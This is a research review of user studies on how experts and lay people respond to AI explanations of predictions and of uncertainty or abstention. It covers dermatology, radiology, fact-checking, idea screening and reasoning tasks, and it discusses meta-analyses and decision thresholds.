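Explanations of uncertainty can therefore teach people to predict when a model will be unsure. Testing those predictions is more demanding than asking whether people like the explanations. Examples chosen by a person were hardly better than random ones, so people may not judge well which explanations will be informative. But the participants predicted the model's uncertainty and did not have to find or correct errors, which a model can make even when it is certain. Knowledge of machine learning may also have helped them in a way that medical or legal training would not.

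The other study tested the fact-checking method also called CLUE. Sun and colleagues used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit 12 native English speakers who were not professional fact-checkers. They ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. Two came from versions of CLUE, and the third came from a prompt that only asked the model to explain its uncertainty.

Raters ranked a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time, compared with 28% for the simple prompt. For overall quality, the figures were 68% and 33%. Each pair adds up to about 100%, so the CLUE figures combine both versions of CLUE. Random ranking would put one of those two versions first 67% of the time. By this measure, raters slightly preferred CLUE on helpfulness and had almost no preference on overall quality. Sun and colleagues report that both versions ranked above the simple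 prompt, but they also found only moderate to low agreement between raters.

Raters slightly preferred the version of CLUE that scored lower on the automatic test of faithfulness. Sun and colleagues suggest that the more faithful version read less naturally because it stuck closely to the phrases it was given, some of which were fragments. A study that chose its explanations by rater preference could therefore test the less faithful ones. The researchers call for tests with professional fact-checkers that measure error detection, efficiency and calibrated trust.

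### What experts ask for

*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians in Belgium: five radiologists, four urologists and two radiation oncologists. Seven had used AI in their work. A recurring concern was that AI gives an answer even when a physician would remain uncertain. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

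This sounds like a request for abstention, but the same physicians thought AI would be most valuable in diagnostic "gray zones", where they trusted it least. A system that abstained in those cases would avoid false certainty but give no answer where physicians most wanted help. Explaining why it abstained might be useful if the explanation identified something they could act on, such as a poor scan, but the interviews can't show whether such an explanation would improve a diagnosis.

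Radiologists in another survey were less interested in help with hard cases. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents training in radiology. Very few thought machine learning would be most useful for rare or difficult diagnoses. Respondents more often chose routine diagnostic tasks, managing workflow and flagging urgent findings. Selective prediction fits these preferences fairly well, because the system can answer the easy cases and leave the rest to the radiologist.

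Of the 46 respondents, 42 said they needed a model to be explainable before they could trust it. Yet most said a model without explanations could still have a role in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. They evaluate a model by its performance first, then its confidence, and then the quality of its explanations. Explanations may therefore matter less to them than the first result suggests.

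Respondents also reported what they would do if a model's diagnosis differed from their own. Sixteen residents and ten senior radiologists said they would examine the model's explanation, and only three of the 46 respondents said they would not trust its diagnosis at all. This is encouraging for explanations of predictions, but a system that abstains gives no diagnosis to disagree with, so experts who look for an explanation only when they disagree might never read its reason for abstaining.

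Respondents also had preferences about the form of explanations:

- Most of both groups wanted the model to focus on relevant image features and to provide heat maps.
- Among senior radiologists, 86% wanted explanations that used standard radiological terms and scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS system for breast imaging. No residents chose this option.
- Counterfactuals were the least popular type of explanation, chosen by 33%, although they are one of the main methods that researchers have developed for explaining abstention.

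A user study that recruited only residents could easily miss what senior radiologists want. But these survey answers are about explaining predictions, and a radiologist who has no use for a counterfactual about a diagnosis might still want to know what would have allowed the system to answer. Ketabi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not treat model confidence as a major form of explanation when designing the survey.

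The professional fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) asked more directly for explanations of uncertainty. They wanted explanations that they could verify and replicate, and that would account for uncertainty and gaps in the information. They valued concise explanations, but Warren and colleagues argue that even these should include the details needed to check the model's process.

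Warren and colleagues later tested part of this request in their experiment with lay participants, whose decisions did not significantly improve. The fact-checkers may still be right about what they need, because professionals might use such explanations better, and the explanations in the experiment did not identify missing evidence. A fact-checker who learned that no source gave the date of a photograph, for example, would know what to look for next.

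Experts in both fields also wanted explanations to resemble their own reasoning. The fact-checkers expected explanations to follow human processes, and the radiologists in the prostate study preferred heat maps that highlighted the same areas they would. Familiar explanations are probably easier to understand and check. But in the blood-cell study, the explanations that made experts more confident in wrong predictions were those that matched their own doubts. And the heat map that helped radiologists find a missed lesion drew their attention to something they had not seen.

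## Experts who are shown explanations of ordinary predictions

Hundreds of clinicians have taken part in experiments on prediction explanations, compared with five in the blood-cell study. The results don't transfer directly to explanations of abstention, but in both cases experts need much the same help in correcting their mistakes without abandoning correct judgments.

### Skin disease, with and without medical training

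*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on the public and on doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or ordinary moles. They judged every photograph once with AI and once without it. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs for every participant. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The other groups also saw one of three explanations: a heat map, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

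The AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. This average combines large changes in opposite directions, shown here in percentage points:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The order is the same in both columns, so whatever helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation made the gain about 1.6 times as large and the loss about 1.4 times as large. People followed the AI more but were hardly any better at choosing when to follow it.

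Such an explanation therefore helps overall only if the AI is right often enough. The written version raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, and the written explanation gave the best overall result. Withheld answers are less reliable, with 60% of them right in the thousand-case example, so adding a written explanation would barely raise accuracy compared with showing the answers alone.

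GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever label the classifier had given. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetric too. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented features. More often, the explanations cited criteria that the photograph met only partly, which is harder for a lay reader to notice.

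In the second experiment, which was much harder, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice typed their three most likely diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. That figure rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT News, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their average was highest in that condition, but the difference from the written explanation was not statistically significant (p = .268). The 95% interval runs from about 21 points worse with the explanation to four points better. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that clinicians need written explanations to benefit from AI, and it doesn't establish that the explanations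 hurt them.

### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their training, but the scoring may account for much of it. The physicians started out right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would score zero both times, even though she had accepted an error. Lay participants had only two options and started at about 70%, so every switch to a wrong answer lowered their score.

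The researchers also labelled participants "deferential" if they were right only on photographs where the AI was right. But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70% to 80% chance of missing all of the two or three photographs the AI got wrong, so she could easily be labelled deferential. This also weakens the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with, because less accurate people are more likely to miss those photographs whatever they think of the AI.

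A group of 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison is better evidence that training matters than the one between the physicians and the public, who did very different tasks.

The written explanations may also have helped physicians judge which of their diagnoses were right. The correlation between a physician's confidence and her accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are shaky can order a biopsy or ask a colleague, even if the explanation hasn't led her to the right answer. However, almost every unaided answer was wrong, so accuracy varied very little without AI, which may partly explain the low correlation.

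Some participants saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own answer, then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of people who answered first. Among physicians shown written explanations, the share labelled deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's suggestion came first, but the label is a poor measure of deference in this group.

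*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports that explanations did not improve clinicians' accuracy but did increase their trust in the system and in their own diagnoses. Trust rose more when the system's explanation overlapped with the clinician's own. Agreement about the reasons seems to reassure people, as it may have in the blood-cell study, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

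### Heat maps and a biased model

A heat map could protect an expert by showing that the model relied on the wrong part of an image. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment that *JAMA* published in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician reviewed nine patients, with the same three possible diagnoses as in the team's later study of abstention. Some predictions came from a standard model, and others came from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

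Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the results, reports that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model and its explanations than they were unaided. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

The standard model's predictions alone raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so the explanations accounted for perhaps 1.5 points of the 4.4-point gain. With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. At the upper end, the heat maps would have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The experiment shows that the heat maps were not a reliable safeguard, but it can't rule out a useful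 partial effect.

To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted something irrelevant and then conclude that the prediction was unreliable. The second step is not obvious, because a model can be right for a bad reason. For example, a model that diagnoses pneumonia in every elderly patient will be right about those who have it. A clinician who sees that the model used a bad reason has found an error in its reasoning, but she still has to examine the patient to find out whether the diagnosis is wrong.

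Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. The explanations highlighted the words behind each prediction. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when those words indicated gender, such as "she", than when they related to the job, such as "research". Participants suspected bias, with some justification, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. The explanations changed which predictions people rejected without helping them reject the wrong ones.

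### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

Persuasive text may have more influence when experts judge whether a new idea deserves funding, because that is harder to verify than a diagnosis, which a doctor can sometimes check against an X-ray. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 entries to a health equity competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. Evaluators decided whether each entry met the minimum standard for the next round. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it.

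People with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, the written reasons made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with reasons. Perhaps they could check a factual claim against the entry but could not similarly check a claim that the idea was not very original.

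The effects were similar for the 72 evaluators whom the researchers classed as experts and the 156 others. These experts worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. Many probably knew the selection process well, but they didn't need professional training in health to qualify, so the result is weak evidence of how a doctor or an epidemiologist would respond.

Following a recommendation more often is a problem only if the recommendation is wrong. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of a later version of the work, says the researchers used the judgements of four human experts as their benchmark. People who worked without AI agreed with GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time without seeing them, while both groups that saw them agreed about 75% of the time. Most of the increase in agreement therefore came from the recommendation itself.

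Published accounts of the experiment differ on whether explained recommendations improved decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper, reports that both kinds of AI help improved on human decisions, and that the written reasons increased compliance but not quality. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only recommendations without reasons improved quality. The reasons brought no benefit in either version, but it remains unclear whether they also cancelled the benefit of the recommendation.

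Wright also reports that the reasons had their largest effect when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Evaluators who saw them turned down more entries that the four experts would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly ignoring bad advice. The four experts' opinion is a reasonable benchmark for a first screening, but it can't show which projects would have succeeded.

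Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse activity. Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective recommendation to reject an entry were more likely to override it, especially when the recommendation came with reasons. The researchers note that reading carefully might protect people from bad advice, but that people who already disagreed might equally have gone looking for support.

### When explanations help

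Explanations seem to make little difference on average across many experiments. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* quotes a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, which found that explanations did not change how well people and AI performed together. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations written by language models. People relied on the AI somewhat more when it gave an explanation, but their accuracy did not change substantially, however persuasive the explanation was.

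*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight doctors give to AI advice, but don't necessarily help them recognise bad advice. An average effect close to zero could still include some explanations that help and others that do harm.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays and simulated AI advice to 220 physicians, including radiologists. Some physicians saw local explanations, which marked the relevant area of the X-ray, while others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with typical examples of a diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians who saw local explanations were more accurate and spent less time considering the advice than those who saw global ones. This advantage did not extend to wrong advice. The experiment compared only these two kinds of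 explanation, so it did not measure how much either would add to a prediction shown without one.

A radiologist can check a marked area quickly, just by looking at it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues on whether explanations work better when they take less effort to scrutinise. In their experiments, lay participants solved mazes with an AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. However, following a line through a maze takes no expertise, and few medical diagnoses can be checked so clearly.

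An expert can confirm an abstention explanation such as "The BNP result is missing" in the patient's record within a few seconds, but an explanation that lists several hundred pixel values is impractical to check.

Explanations can also be wrong when the advice is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 136 participants with varying knowledge of birds identified bird species. Wrong explanations affected how much participants relied on the AI and how well they did with its help, and the effects depended on expertise. Suppose the AI correctly identifies a bird but cites a white wing bar that the bird doesn't have. A novice may learn a false rule from this, while a birdwatcher may notice the mistake and reject the correct identification.

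The equivalent for abstention would be a system that is right to withhold its answer but gives the wrong cause. An expert who checks the stated cause and finds nothing wrong might decide the abstention was a false alarm and take too little care over the case.

### Using explanations to repair a model

An expert who can't tell whether one diagnosis is wrong may still recognise that a model relies on the wrong features. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered each skin image until the classifier changed its prediction, and dermatologists described what differed between the two versions. Some differences were medically sensible, such as the pattern of pigment in the mole. Others, such as the texture of the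 surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, were features that a classifier should not depend on.

This is good evidence that experts can use explanations to locate flaws in a model, but catching a wrong diagnosis in the clinic is a different task. The dermatologists compared pairs of images to understand the classifiers, and had no patient waiting for a decision. A classifier that is sensitive to colour balance can also still be right about most photographs, so finding the flaw doesn't show which individual predictions to reject.

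Experts are more likely to find a flaw when they know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to depend on artificial clues in the training images, then tested whether explanations would reveal that dependence to someone who did not know about the clue. The explanations, which included heat maps and rankings of the training examples that most affected a prediction, were ineffective in that situation, especially when the clue had no definite location, as with a blurred background. A heat map can highlight a small label in the corner, but it has no obvious way to represent blur that affects the whole picture.

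Some heat maps also suggested that a model depended on an artificial clue when it did not. A developer who trusted them could spend weeks trying to fix a fault the model never had. When a system abstains because of a poor-quality scan, the cause may be similarly hard to show on a heat map, because it can affect the whole image rather than one particular place. A message that names the problem ("the image is out of focus") is likely to help the expert more than a map of influential pixels, if the system can identify the problem correctly.

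Examples can make errors harder to see. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments with 349 people on a classifier of handwritten digits. Participants who saw similar digits from the training data as an explanation judged the classifier's misclassifications to be more correct than participants who saw no examples did. This may be because the examples show how the mistake came about, which makes it look reasonable. For instance, a badly written 9 that the classifier has read as a 4 does resemble some of the 4s it learned from.

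That might be appropriate if the question is whether the classifier's mistake was understandable, but it doesn't help someone who has to correct the digit. A clinician who sees a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia next to three similar patients with pneumonia has the same problem, unless the display also includes similar patients without pneumonia.

People can do better when they see many errors together. In *Clarify* (2024), Lee, Lam and colleagues asked non-experts to look at a classifier's results and describe, in a short phrase, the kind of image it kept getting wrong. A description might be "waterbirds photographed on land". Software then used the description to retrain the classifier, and its accuracy improved on the groups of images where it had performed worst.

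A professional who handles one case at a time may never see such a pattern, and may not think the model's faults are her concern. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed explanations for child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The screeners' job was to decide about a child, so they treated a wrong risk score mainly as a reason to rely on their own judgement and did not try to correct the model.

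An organisation that wants both kinds of help could collect experts' responses to abstentions and review them together. If 40 radiologists' notes over a month mention the same scanner, an engineer has something to investigate, even though none of the radiologists was trying to repair the model. None of these debugging studies tested this. Their participants also looked for faults in models that always answered, so the studies can't show whether reasons for abstaining would make the faults easier to find.

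### Reasons for an answer and reasons for doubt

In the skin experiment, written explanations did harm by persuading lay people to accept wrong answers. A system that withholds its answer removes that danger, because people have no answer to accept. A persuasive explanation of an abstention would instead make people doubt their own first opinion. This could lead a doctor to correct a wrong diagnosis, but it could also lead a doctor to abandon a right one or order a scan that the patient doesn't need.

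The competition experiment is the nearest comparison, since a written case for rejecting an entry consists of reasons to doubt it. Evaluators gave those reasons too much weight, at least by the standard of the four experts. But their doubts were about the entry itself, while an abstention explanation is about the system's ability to judge the case. A clinician who reads that the training data contained no patients like this one learns nothing about whether the patient has heart failure, so she should not change her estimate. Some clinicians may change it anyway, as Jabbour and colleagues suspected physicians did in their later experiment when they saw only a notice of deferral.

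If the system shows its answer along with the reasons for its doubt, the answer could make experts more likely to accept it while the reasons make them less likely to. The prediction experiments can't show which effect would be stronger, because their explanations supported the answer on the screen. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues did compare reasons for uncertainty with reasons for the verdict, but it was too small to be conclusive.

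In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts read explanations of suggested diagnoses and were then asked what was missing. They wanted to know how uncertain the prediction was and how reliable the explanation was. Some also suggested matching explanations to the complexity of the case and giving less experienced doctors more detail.

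Clinicians may be less interested in how a model works than its developers expect. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the development of a system that predicts the risk of cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The first version showed only a risk score. One clinician was troubled by a score of 1% because she could not compare it with her own judgement, even though it agreed with the clinicians' conclusion. A timeline of the video proved useful because it marked the sections with a higher predicted risk, which the clinicians could watch again. The developers had assumed that the clinicians would want a technical explanation of the model.

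The case study did not establish that the timeline made diagnoses more accurate, but it suggests a kind of abstention explanation that an expert could check without knowing anything about the model. For instance, the timeline could mark the seconds when a blanket covered the infant's legs, and the clinician could watch that part and decide whether to record another video.

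## How far the effect depends on the domain

Written explanations strongly swayed laypeople who judged skin photographs, but explanations made little difference to laypeople who checked facts. Explanations may matter more in dermatology than in fact-checking, but any of several other differences between the studies might also explain the results. The dermatology AI was right on 83% of the photographs, while the fact-checking AI was right on half of the claims. Participants in the skin study gave a diagnosis, whereas those in the fact-checking study only chose whether to rely on a verdict, and they could open the documents behind it.

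A difference in model accuracy could by itself make the effect of explanations appear to depend on the domain when it doesn't. If people in both fields reacted to written explanations exactly as they did in the skin study, the explanations would raise the average accuracy of decisions made with the dermatology AI by about 2.9 percentage points and lower it by nearly one point with the fact-checking AI.

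Studies also differ in when participants see the AI's suggestion. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Trust is the Same* that some researchers show it immediately, while others make participants commit to an answer first. Most studies measure only final performance, which, according to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), makes it hard to generalise about how and when explanations help.

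Participants may also differ between domains. Cau and Spano (2025) studied need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people who scored low on this trait and increased it among people who scored high. If two professions attract people who differ on this trait, comparing the professions will mix the trait's effect with the domain's.

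Experiments that change only the task are better evidence. The available ones recruited students or laypeople and used systems that always gave an answer.

### The same design with different tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 207 university students. Two used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person picks the picture that completes a pattern of shapes. The other used questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) that require deductive reasoning about a written passage.

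In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle before seeing any AI output, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a written explanation or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though accuracy had not improved.

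AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a similar result when people matched papers with suitable peer reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text believed it helped, yet explanations made their decisions significantly worse.

The second puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them, so written explanations, heat maps and probabilities did not clearly improve on the prediction alone. Students with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the AI's probability for every option accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%, though the differences in correction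 between groups were not quite significant (p = .055).

Explanations worked much better on the LSAT questions. Eighty students in four groups answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six.

| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
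| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the LSAT questions, the AI's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points over the prediction alone. On the puzzles, the acceptance and correction rates imply an accuracy of 57.0% with written explanations, which is within 3.5 points of every other group that had AI help. The LSAT result is also unusual because students both accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. The gain in accuracy was significant, but the evidence on correction is less certain because Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for both outcomes, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

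Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the task from that of the AI model or the quality of its explanations. The two tasks used different models, and the one that explained the puzzles had trouble counting shapes, so the researchers sometimes had to supply the counts. They suggest that the domain may matter because a written argument suits a written problem, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes.

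The LSAT experiment shows how much the quality of explanations can matter. Students who read the experts' explanations, which came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), scored 17 points lower than students who read the AI's explanations, though both groups saw the same AI answers. A researcher who had tested only the experts' explanations might have concluded that explanations do little for logical reasoning.

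Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been under a form of selective prediction. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students whose answers it used. But they devised the rule after the experiment, and no student knew that a system had abstained. The rule might also fail on the LSAT questions, where the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

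In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared two tasks that differed in how much people felt they knew about them. One group of 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and another group of 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they had more prior knowledge of the reoffending task.

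Everyone made 32 predictions, first alone and then with the model's help. One group saw only the model's prediction, and four others also saw an explanation:

- feature importance, meaning how much each input matters to the model
- feature contribution, meaning how far each input pushed this prediction
- similar cases
- a counterfactual

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. They found that the effects differed greatly between the tasks. A longer journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports that many explanations brought none of these benefits on the task people knew little about. On the more familiar task, feature contributions brought more of them.

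Recognising uncertainty is close to the purpose of an abstention explanation, so if the result carries over, a list of the inputs that made the model uncertain should help specialists more than novices. But the participants only felt that they knew more about reoffending, and many people have firm opinions about crime without being able to predict it. The tasks also used different data, so the difference may not be due to knowledge.

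### What the meta-analyses add

The meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes in the previous section covers far more tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). This second comparison varied widely:

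| Group of results | g, compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| Person better alone | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Creating content | 0.19 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 |
| Images | 0.07 |
| Text | −0.17 |
| Numbers | −1.08 |
| Explanation shown | −0.25 |
| No explanation | −0.21 |

Neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. The type of data did, but much of its apparent effect may come from whether people or the AI were better at the task. With numerical data, people using AI did 1.05 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. That is almost the same as the 1.08 in the table, so the AI alone must have done better than people alone nearly every time. With images, people using AI did 0.69 standard deviations better than the AI alone.

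The results with and without explanations come from different experiments with different tasks, so comparing them has the weakness described at the start of this section. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations interact with other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

A newer analysis by the same researchers, limited to generative AI, is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers. Working with AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI explained itself (p = .002). This is consistent with the LSAT experiment. One possible reason is that a language model's explanation often contains part of the work, such as the steps of an argument.

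However, the finding is exploratory. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments in which the AI gave explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

Both analyses also covered experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the work. In the 2026 analysis, this division of labour was associated with better results. Deferral divides work in this way, and the 2024 analysis includes an example by Hemmer and colleagues. Their model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and passed the rest to a person. People and the model together were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. This result is encouraging for deferral,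 but it doesn't show whether explaining each deferral would have helped.

### Checking the reason and acting on it

Researchers can make testable predictions from specific properties of the work, such as whether the expert can immediately check the AI's reason for abstaining. Categories like "medicine" and "law" are too broad to explain a difference between studies. A radiologist with a scan on the screen and a GP on the telephone both practise medicine, but only the radiologist can immediately check a claim that the image is blurred.

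An abstention explanation should help more when the expert can check the stated reason against available evidence. The maze experiments with lay participants support this, as does the competition experiment, in which written reasons influenced evaluators more on criteria they could not easily check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the related argument that explanations rarely enable people and AI together to outperform either alone. The LSAT result also fits, because a student can compare each step of an argument with the passage.

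The puzzle results don't fit a simple version of this prediction, because the explanations added nothing even though every shape was on the screen. Checking takes skill as well as evidence, and students working alone solved only a quarter of the puzzles in the larger experiment.

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), participants could remove words from a biography and see whether the AI changed its prediction of the person's profession. This can confirm that a word affected the prediction, but not that the word was a good reason for it.

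A reason can also be easy to check but tell the expert nothing new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, all three types of explanation made people more accurate at judging whether a text was deceptive. In the other, explanations helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The reanalysis estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do using only people's unaided answers, and how much better it could do if it also had the explanations. For positive and negative texts, there was almost no room for improvement, because the explanations contained little information that people had not already used.

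Explaining an abstention therefore probably helps most when the reason takes a long time to find but only seconds to confirm, such as a missing page in a 400-page file.

The effect may also depend on whether the expert can obtain the missing information. If the laboratory is closed, an explanation such as "the BNP result is missing" may only make a clinician less confident. Experiments have hardly tested this. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a fixed set of records, and participants in the fact-checking experiment could choose "do more research" but never did the research. A direct test would let half of the participants request the missing item and compare how much the explanation helped each half.

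### Several labels and unequal mistakes

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that clinicians may have neglected a condition that had no score when other conditions had one. If so, an explanation should help more when the AI withholds one label but shows others than when the withheld label is the only one. Nobody appears to have tested this by varying the number of labels on the same cases.

The effect also depends on the number of possible answers. An expert who detects a wrong answer also knows the right one if there are only two options, but still has to choose among seven if the task is to identify one of eight types of blood cell. The same explanation could therefore improve error detection in both tasks but correction only in the two-option task.

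The relative cost of mistakes affects whether a change in the expert's opinion changes the decision. Let M be the cost of missing a condition and F the cost of a false alarm. If the condition has probability p, doing nothing costs pM on average and acting costs (1 − p)F. Acting is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

An explanation that lowers an expert's estimate by ten points can change the decision in one domain and not in another, because the threshold for acting depends on how bad each kind of error is. A doctor who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. If the AI's reason for abstaining lowers her estimate from 30% to 20%, she still treats. A fact-checker who considers calling a true claim false nine times as bad as letting a false claim pass should publish a verdict of "false" only if he is more than 90%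 sure. If the AI explains that it abstained because two sources conflict, his estimate might fall from 95% to 85%, and he would hold the verdict back.

An explanation should change more decisions in domains where experts' estimates tend to lie near the threshold. Whether those changes are improvements depends on whether the explanation gave experts a good reason to change their estimates. This prediction remains untested. Cohen and colleagues paid students the same amount for each right answer, so every mistake cost the same.

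### Feedback and the expert's own skill

An expert who learns the right answer after each case can work out how far to trust the AI's stated reasons. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition with such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

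Explanations with feedback were associated with a performance gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30), while explanations without feedback were associated with a loss (g = −0.31). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The estimated gain is based on only 24 results, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

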